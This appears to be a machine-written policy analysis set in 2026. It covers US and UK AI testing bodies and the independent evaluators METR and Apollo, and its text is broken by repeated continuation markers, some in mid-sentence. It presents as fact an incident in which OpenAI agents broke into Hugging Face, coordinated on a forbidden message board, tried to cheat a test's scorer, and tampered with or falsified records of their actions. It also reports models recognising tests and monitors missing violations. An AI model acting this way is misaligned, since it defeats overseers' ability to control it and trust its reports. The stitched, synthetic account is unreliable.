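Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued in the letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026) that open findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Budd's press release at first described a bipartisan coalition of senators, but the letter has only his signature.

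In August, five Democratic senators complained about "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatened national security (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The copy of their letter posted by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) has six addressees, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, but not NIST's director or anyone from CAISI. The senators evidently did not think that the government's main AI testers were in charge of testing policy.

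Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about Chinese censorship, although Trump's own plan had told it to do so as appropriate (Khanna, 2026). Findings like these embarrass Beijing and are of little use to hackers, so it's hard to see what the government gains by keeping them secret.

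By then Fall had left too. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed in July that he was stepping down after three months, and gave no reason, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Axios' sources said he had resigned. Khanna's letter also describes a resignation, but elsewhere refers to reports that the White House had ousted him. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. The same month, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

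### The move towards the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises the story, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. If so, the centre already answered partly to the White House around the time Burns lost his job. Budd seems to have understood this in June, since he addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy.

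In November, ABC News cited two former officials who described the informal reporting to a White House office. Nobody has announced whether the three officials moved.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. They have not produced an example of an altered finding, but they have reasons to worry. Cairncross, who would receive the centre's reports, helped to stop it publishing them. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord, so a test showing that one of them had released a dangerous model would now count against the president's policy. That public commitment meets one of Joshua Rovner's two conditions for pressure on analysts. The other is serious opposition at home, which public anxiety about AI could create.

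Supporters of the move reply that the centre needs the attention. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to those making decisions about AI. The events of June support this. Fall reported to NIST's director, who reported to Lutnick, who reported to the president, while Jassy rang a cabinet secretary directly. A CAISI official with a desk at the White House might have been able to say whether Amazon's complaint was unusual.

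More attention might also bring more money, which the centre badly needs. Congress provides $10 million a year, the figure ABC News gives. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it includes a loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly pays to upgrade government computer systems. The loan is temporary, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can plan on. Even $15 million is less than the Office of Technology Assessment spent in 1995, before adjusting for inflation, and about a sixth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. A bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorise more money and establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

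The supporters identified the problem correctly, but so far the centre has drawn closer to the White House without any announced increase in its budget. Jack Davis's suggestion of lending analysts to policymakers for a year or two would have dealt with it more safely. Three officials could advise Kratsios while the centre kept its own chain of command and continued to publish. An informal reporting line is worse than a loan or an open transfer, because outsiders can't tell who has the authority to change a report. Robert Gates's main safeguard was that members of Congress could catch a slanted report, which they can't do if it is never published.

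### December 2026

The administration has meanwhile given other bodies much of the work of assessing AI risk. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks. The study will cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and control of the models. The council's members include David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March and favoured light regulation.

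In early December the six companies that signed the September accord (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits themselves, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. CAISSI's role is unclear. It could check the auditors' work, but it would need more staff and a right to see the results.

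### What a recruit would learn from this

A researcher at an AI company who was offered the job of CAISSI director would know that the last two directors lasted four days and three months. No public evidence connects either departure to a test result, which is mildly reassuring. But Burns apparently lost the job because of a former employer, and that is harder to guard against than a controversial report. Most people who know frontier models well have worked for one of a handful of companies, and they can't predict which company the White House will next come into conflict with.

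The researcher would also take a considerable financial risk for a post that might not last a week. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so the researcher would have to sell any shares in the company or stay out of decisions about it.

The prospects for technical staff look better. A Democratic administration hired Christiano despite opposition from NIST staff, and he was still head of AI safety in mid-2026. But he is one case, other staff have left the centre, and new employees have little protection during probation. They also earn far less than they would in industry. Before June, they could partly make up for this by publishing work that a university or company would recognise. A scientist who now spends two years on unpublished evaluations will have much less to show the next employer.

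These conditions could affect the centre's findings even if nobody in the White House asks for a change. The next director will know what happened to Burns and may check with Cairncross or Kratsios before putting an awkward conclusion in writing. Staff who expect to leave soon also have to think about their next job, and the best-paid jobs are at the companies they test. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the institute. Nothing suggests that she had favoured the company, but such moves are common, and the centre's low pay makes them more tempting.

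### The centre on the four tests

The centre has had very good access to AI models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, its staff and their British colleagues tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. But this access depends on the companies' goodwill, and the NSA is now responsible for the most sensitive work on cyberattacks.

The centre's candour is difficult to judge from what it has published, because under Trump it has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models, and criticism of those is welcome in Washington. Its reported refusal to accept Anthropic's first repairs is better evidence, though the administration was angry with Anthropic at the time. A harder test would be a bad result for a company the White House favours, but the public would not know if there had been one.

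In response to the centre's work, OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic changed its safeguards. There is no public evidence that a test result has led the government to act against a model or kept it from doing so.

The centre has survived a change of president, the 2025 staff cuts and two changes of name, which is more than many people expected in February 2025. It probably helped that the centre is a small part of an old, uncontroversial agency and that the companies support it. OpenAI, for example, called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. But even without closing the centre, the White House could still remove its director, stop its reports and redirect its senior staff within six months.

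## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier AI models for the British government and studies how to make them safer. It grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 and has outlasted the science department that housed it. AISI has no legal right to see a model and cannot delay a release. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

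### From task force to institute

Sunak's government gave the task force £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He reported directly to Sunak as well as to the science secretary. When he arrived in June 2023, the science department employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI.

The task force also did a little forecasting. In its second progress report, that October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) expected that in the first half of 2024 a few companies would finish training models that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities". Several stronger models appeared that spring, though the year's largest jump arguably came in September, with OpenAI's first reasoning model. The forecast looked about eight months ahead, a much shorter horizon than that of the Office of Net Assessment's long-range work.

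In November 2023 the task force became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission is close to that of a long-horizon unit, but ministers expected AISI to pursue it largely by testing the models available at the time. Its scientists would not declare any model safe, take responsibility for a company's decision to release one, or write regulations.

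The paper proposed testing for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control. For loss of control, it suggested tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. The founders had identified this danger three years before it was a main subject of the letter to Burnham.

The new arrangement put a department and its secretary of state between AISI and the prime minister, but Hogarth stayed on as chair and AISI's leaders kept close personal links with Downing Street.

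### The 2025 renaming

Science secretary Peter Kyle announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department.

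AISI's remit shrank less than its new name suggests. It did lose some ground, since the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things to test. But Kyle kept in the remit the risk that AI systems might become dangerous without people directing them, and AISI went on studying how well models persuade people and how many users rely on them for emotional support.

On the day of the announcement, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. AISI was therefore testing the models of a company that other officials wanted as a partner.

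### After the science department

By September 2026 the government had abolished DSIT and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, on the page where de Zoete and Burnikell presented their warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

In practice AISI answers to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. He has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new department, according to the address on the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee. Government announcements don't make clear which of the two formally houses AISI, but much of the work now seems to go through the Cabinet Office. Narayan writes to MPs from there, and in October the Cabinet Office and AISI issued a joint statement, Cabinet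 Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, so AISI's findings have a short route to senior ministers. But the Cabinet Office's earlier strategy and horizon-scanning teams rarely lasted long after their sponsors left.

### What the testers have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of about £66 million a year. Narayan (2026) said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it had over a hundred technical staff. They test leading models before and after release and carry out their own safety research. AISI has also given more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

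The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is the closest AISI has come to long-horizon assessment. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI found that the best models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also got past the safeguards of every system it tested, though on one recent model this took an expert more than seven hours instead of ten minutes.

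The report measured past progress and left readers to project future progress themselves, which is risky because the rate can change. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI found the length of hacking task a model could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models. If a model can now complete a task that takes a human expert one hour, in two years it would reach eight-hour tasks at the eight-month rate and about 28-hour tasks at a five-month rate. A minister who planned in December around the eight-month figure would have been badly out of date by spring, and AISI has found that the strongest models since then are improving even faster.

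Ministers have told Parliament that AISI also looks for paths towards superintelligence (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). AISI's main publication on the subject, *Technical primer*, came out on the same day as the letter to Burnham. It describes how AI could speed up its own development, gives reasons why progress might slow instead, and lists evidence that governments should ask for. This is much closer to what Willmoore Kendall wanted from analysts than a predicted date for superintelligence would be.

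Test results have had a more immediate use. AI companies describe the safety testing of new models in documents called system cards, which often credit AISI. In September 2025 OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Because a company chooses what goes into its system card, outsiders mainly see the problems it is willing to discuss.

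In April 2026 AISI found Anthropic's Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any other model it had tested. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the finding alongside a government warning to British companies. The warning followed the announcement of models that could quickly find weak defences, so AISI's test may have reinforced a decision that ministers would have made anyway.

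### The letter of 29 November

In their four-page letter, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence suggested this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

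A German blog gives a fuller account of the figures behind these judgements, mixed with its own opinions, in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Subject | Figure in the letter | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| AI work that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from half a day early in 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads, with people supervising | 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February | Anthropic |
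| Speed at which models improve | About twice as fast as before | METR, an independent evaluator, from internal data |
| Test runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested | 85 per cent | AISI |

Human supervision has not kept pace with the use of AI agents. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50 of those. AI monitors can also miss violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of another model's known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

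The directors' caution seems right. The figures support the claim that companies are quickly handing research over to AI, but two of the most striking come from the companies themselves, which may define a "research task" or "leading" a project generously. A model that writes far more code may not produce far more discoveries. AISI's own finding is more awkward for its work, because if a model recognises a test 85 per cent of the time, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This applies to much of AISI's past testing as well.

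### Whom AISI serves

Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the AI Security Institute (2026) letter, a long-horizon warning, on a Sunday. The next day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He then set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and wide benefits. Downing Street posted the letter that afternoon, ten minutes after its own account of what he had told the MPs, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

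The letter probably gave weight and publicity to a position Burnham was already moving towards. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and he told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. He credited the letter alongside his conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

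Nothing suggests that Burnham's office shaped the letter, and the passages he read out included the directors' doubts. But he has now publicly staked part of his G20 presidency on their judgement. In Joshua Rovner's cases, this kind of commitment preceded pressure on analysts. It would now be harder for the directors to write next autumn that the danger had been overstated, or that a G20 agreement would do little to reduce it.

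Before the letter, AISI's closest link to the prime minister was Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She had led a governance team at OpenAI and earlier worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. Through her, a worrying test result could reach Downing Street without passing through several layers of officials. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are areas meant to attract data centres. She was therefore helping both to promote AI and to judge its dangers, an arrangement Sherman Kent would have disliked. No example of a softened finding has become public, but private advice leaves little for anyone to check.

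Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser. A signed and published letter is a better channel than one person holding two posts, because MPs can compare the letter with what the prime minister does next.

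AISI has been less responsive to Parliament. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

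AISI did appear on 13 October, on a panel that followed one of former and current employees of AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The delay may have been only poor scheduling over the summer, but it still shows whose requests come first. Robert Gates relied on Congress as a second reader to catch slanted reports, and MPs cannot do that if they see AISI's work mainly when ministers choose to publish it.

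### Pay, contracts and later jobs

AISI describes itself as a start-up inside government. It has advertised most research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. This is well above ordinary civil service pay for similar ranks, though AI companies pay their best researchers several times as much. The pay has helped attract people such as Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

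Many AISI staff have come on fixed terms or secondment, which suits researchers who want to try government for a couple of years. Some staff later join AI companies. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before AISI and at OpenAI after it. The prospect of a company job may give testers little reason to go easy on a company, because an AI company is likely to be impressed by someone who broke its safeguards. The temptation is stronger for senior staff, who may have to advise a minister that a company should delay a product worth billions.

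British officials must declare investments that their work could affect. For up to two years after they leave, they may need permission to join an outside employer they have dealt with officially, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules are less suited to frontier AI, where officials routinely join companies they have regulated, than to departments where such moves are occasional.

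The closest links are among the most senior people. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. In *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the role, but considered his closeness to the sector relevant. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the 2023 AI summit and later advised Keir Starmer on AI, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told Narayan in September that Clifford's plan to remain chairman of the public research agency ARIA was "a clear conflict of interest". Neither man worked for AISI, and their appointments do not show that it has favoured Anthropic. Still, a rival company could reasonably ask why so many of the people around British AI policy go on to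 work for Anthropic.

### The case for legal powers

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would turn their voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI an arm's-length body, further from ministers. Starmer's government never introduced it. In January 2026, Narayan was asked what the government could do to delay a model that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. He replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A minister told the Lords that the King's Speech in May contained a bill to let businesses try out products under relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

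Regulation at the point of use works well for an AI system that reads hospital scans, because a health regulator already supervises the hospital. It is much less effective when a criminal has downloaded a model, or when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a law. In a June exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. Anthropic may have fixed the flaws or limited the damage, so the findings do not prove that it should have cancelled the release. But AISI could do nothing if it disagreed with the company's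 judgement.

The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with Burnham in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham replied that AI posed national security risks but could also help solve them. On 12 October the government said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government. Any gap in access may therefore have been short or limited to one company.

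*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of a statutory power to examine models, controls on how companies use them internally, and a power to stop them. According to ai-monitor, the letter to Burnham describes companies using their best models internally for months before any government tester sees them. Testers invited in shortly before release are too late to see what a model has already helped to build.

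The best argument against such powers is that companies cooperate with AISI because it is not a regulator. Engineers can show AISI's scientists a weakness without worrying that the same people will fine the company or block its product. If AISI became an enforcer, company lawyers might hand over only what the law required, and researchers would probably stop talking informally. AISI would also have to justify allowing every model it did not block, although its founders never expected its tests to prove a model safe.

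Some evidence supports this argument. Companies have let AISI test unreleased models, and sometimes models with safeguards switched off, though they had no legal duty to. But their cooperation has been uneven from the start. In April 2024 Politico reported that most companies that had agreed to testing at Sunak's summit were not yet providing models before release. AISI replied that spring that it had tested one model before its launch and was seeing "real engagement" from the leading companies.

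AISI could also have a right to examine models without the power to ban them, while another body used its findings. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence from airlines and manufacturers, but a separate regulator decides whether aircraft may fly. Narayan's speech also supports a right of access, since it compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament created the inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them, and its inspectors had a legal right to enter factories. AISI has the expertise that Narayan praised, but it still has to ask for access to models.

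A British law could not guarantee access on its own, because the main developers are American. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order against foreign users, a company might have to break American law to satisfy AISI. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its British launch and keep using the model in California.

AISI needs some outside supervision too. The government rightly told the Commons about an incident in AISI's own testing, in written statement HCWS314, but AISI should not be the only judge of its own incidents. Companies that lend it powerful models have reason to ask how securely it handles them, and since October it has been helping to work out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents. A law that made companies report accidents and near misses could place the same duty on AISI, with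 someone else to investigate.

Burnham has not promised a law giving AISI new powers. The government is considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its related rules. In a letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham's principle of independent checks, perhaps by experts working inside the companies, could lead to a right of access, but he offered it as the start of a conversation.

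### AISI on the four tests

AISI has had excellent access for a body without legal powers, and it can combine secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks with what it learns from companies. It most needs access inside the companies before a new model is ready for release, but this is where its access is least secure.

AISI has published more candid work than the American centre has been able to since June 2026. Its scientists have reported that they could defeat the safeguards of every model they tested, and its directors have signed a grave warning. In these cases they were criticising companies or describing a general danger. AISI has not yet publicly told ministers that one of their own policies, such as putting AI into public services, is unsafe.

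The institute's clearest effect is that companies have used its work to fix their products. The letter helped Burnham publicly prioritise AI control, but he had already chosen the subject and has not yet had to make a difficult trade-off because of it.

AISI has survived a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its department. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating it. That is a better start than most British units of this kind have had, but AISI is only three years old, and Heath's Central Policy Review Staff lasted twelve. AISI has no statutory footing, so a prime minister who disliked its next letter could close it without asking Parliament.

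## Independent evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that test frontier AI models and examine how AI companies manage the risks. Neither has a legal right to see an unreleased model. Each company decides which external assessors to let in, what to show them, and what they must leave out of their reports. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR.

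### Two ways to pay for an assessor

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside the non-profit that Paul Christiano founded before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. It became independent in December 2023 and mainly studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Apollo Research, which started in London the same year, tests whether models deceive the people who supervise them.

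METR and Apollo take opposite views on payment from AI companies. METR accepts none and relies mostly on donations from foundations and individuals. It also receives funding from AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times CAISI's annual funding from Congress at the time, though it may have to spread the money over several years. Apollo charges the companies it assesses. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market rate, as in longer-established industries, at least until someone finds a better arrangement.

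| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company it assesses | None, but it accepts a lot of free model use | Market rate, never dependent on the result |
| Other income | Donations, but none from employees of frontier AI companies | No grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Conflicts of interest | Reduces them where it can and discloses the rest | Keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that evaluation |
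| Publication | The company may remove non-public details, and METR may reveal that it did | Apollo removes sensitive details itself, and its norms do not cover what a client may cut |

Apollo's rules prevent a company from making the fee depend on a good result, but a client who dislikes one report can still hire another evaluator for the next. METR doesn't have that problem, but it still needs AI companies' permission to see unreleased models. It also receives free use of models, and its investigators used about $400,000 worth during six days at OpenAI.

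Donors can bias an assessor too. Many of METR's donors worry about AI risk and might give more readily after an alarming report. But METR has published findings that would disappoint them, such as its 2025 finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a trial.

The company chooses its assessor under either arrangement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. The developers took part in 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to evaluate them.

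### What the companies let assessors see

METR did its early work for AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Its access has since improved a great deal, and in February and March 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

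METR published that warning before July, when OpenAI's agents spent days coordinating on a message board they were not supposed to have. The incident only loosely resembles what METR warned about, but few of the units in earlier sections gave such a specific warning so soon before something similar happened. The companies had read the warning, or could have, but it did not prevent the incident.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have since received desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.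 METR meets the financial condition but seems not to meet the operational one, because its six staff work in Anthropic's offices and use Anthropic's computers.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

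Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and it heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had tried to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is the closest METR's work comes to long-horizon assessment. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

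METR had secured the right to disclose such redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than redacting evidence without telling readers, because they know how much they are taking on trust. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert can't test METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

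Companies have good reasons to be careful about secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To protect what companies tell it, METR gives unreleased models animal codenames and restricts them to the researchers on that project. METR (2026) also tells staff not to comment on AI companies using non-public information, and to leave sweeping judgements about a company to official statements. These rules are sensible for keeping secrets, but they also prevent some of the people who know most about a company's safety work from speaking frankly about it at a conference or to a journalist.

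### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

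The agreement listed seven questions, which covered what the agents did, the reasoning they gave, whether they hid anything and how far they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, whether the design of the test had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could describe the terms of the agreement and state whether the cuts mattered.

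| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Episodes during training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, to look for more |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents | The unreleased model that accounted for nearly all the rest |
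| OpenAI's response | Conversations with nine researchers about the agents and the data | Any remit to judge its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |

The investigators checked the records OpenAI gave them. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, picked by OpenAI in a search for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. An auditor should test a client's records in this way, but the check worked only because OpenAI kept agreeing to supply more data.

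The team of three could not read that much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. Sol made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The team did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026) added in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to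 deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

OpenAI cut some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators wrote that, apart from those details and the cuts they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI, and readers cannot compare the drafts.

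Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation like this. Fortune (2026), which reported the comparison, called for a regulator that could compel AI companies to hand over evidence. The criticism of the scope is fair, because OpenAI excluded the questions most likely to embarrass it, including whether its safeguards had been adequate and whether its repairs would work. A day before the agreement, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation should cover. The agreement left out three of those topics, including how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reported that METR also wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the work.

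METR was still probably right to accept. No law required OpenAI to admit anyone, and without the report the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account. But the investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent", which is generous given that OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what was in scope.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, and it later named them: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), but did not say what the information was or who received it. On 9 October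 the company defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job and nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

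Outsiders can't settle this, because an employee whose job is to talk to an assessor can still break a rule about what to hand over, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI may have legal reasons for giving no details, but outsiders can't check its account without those details. OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR reported that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. The November agreement followed.

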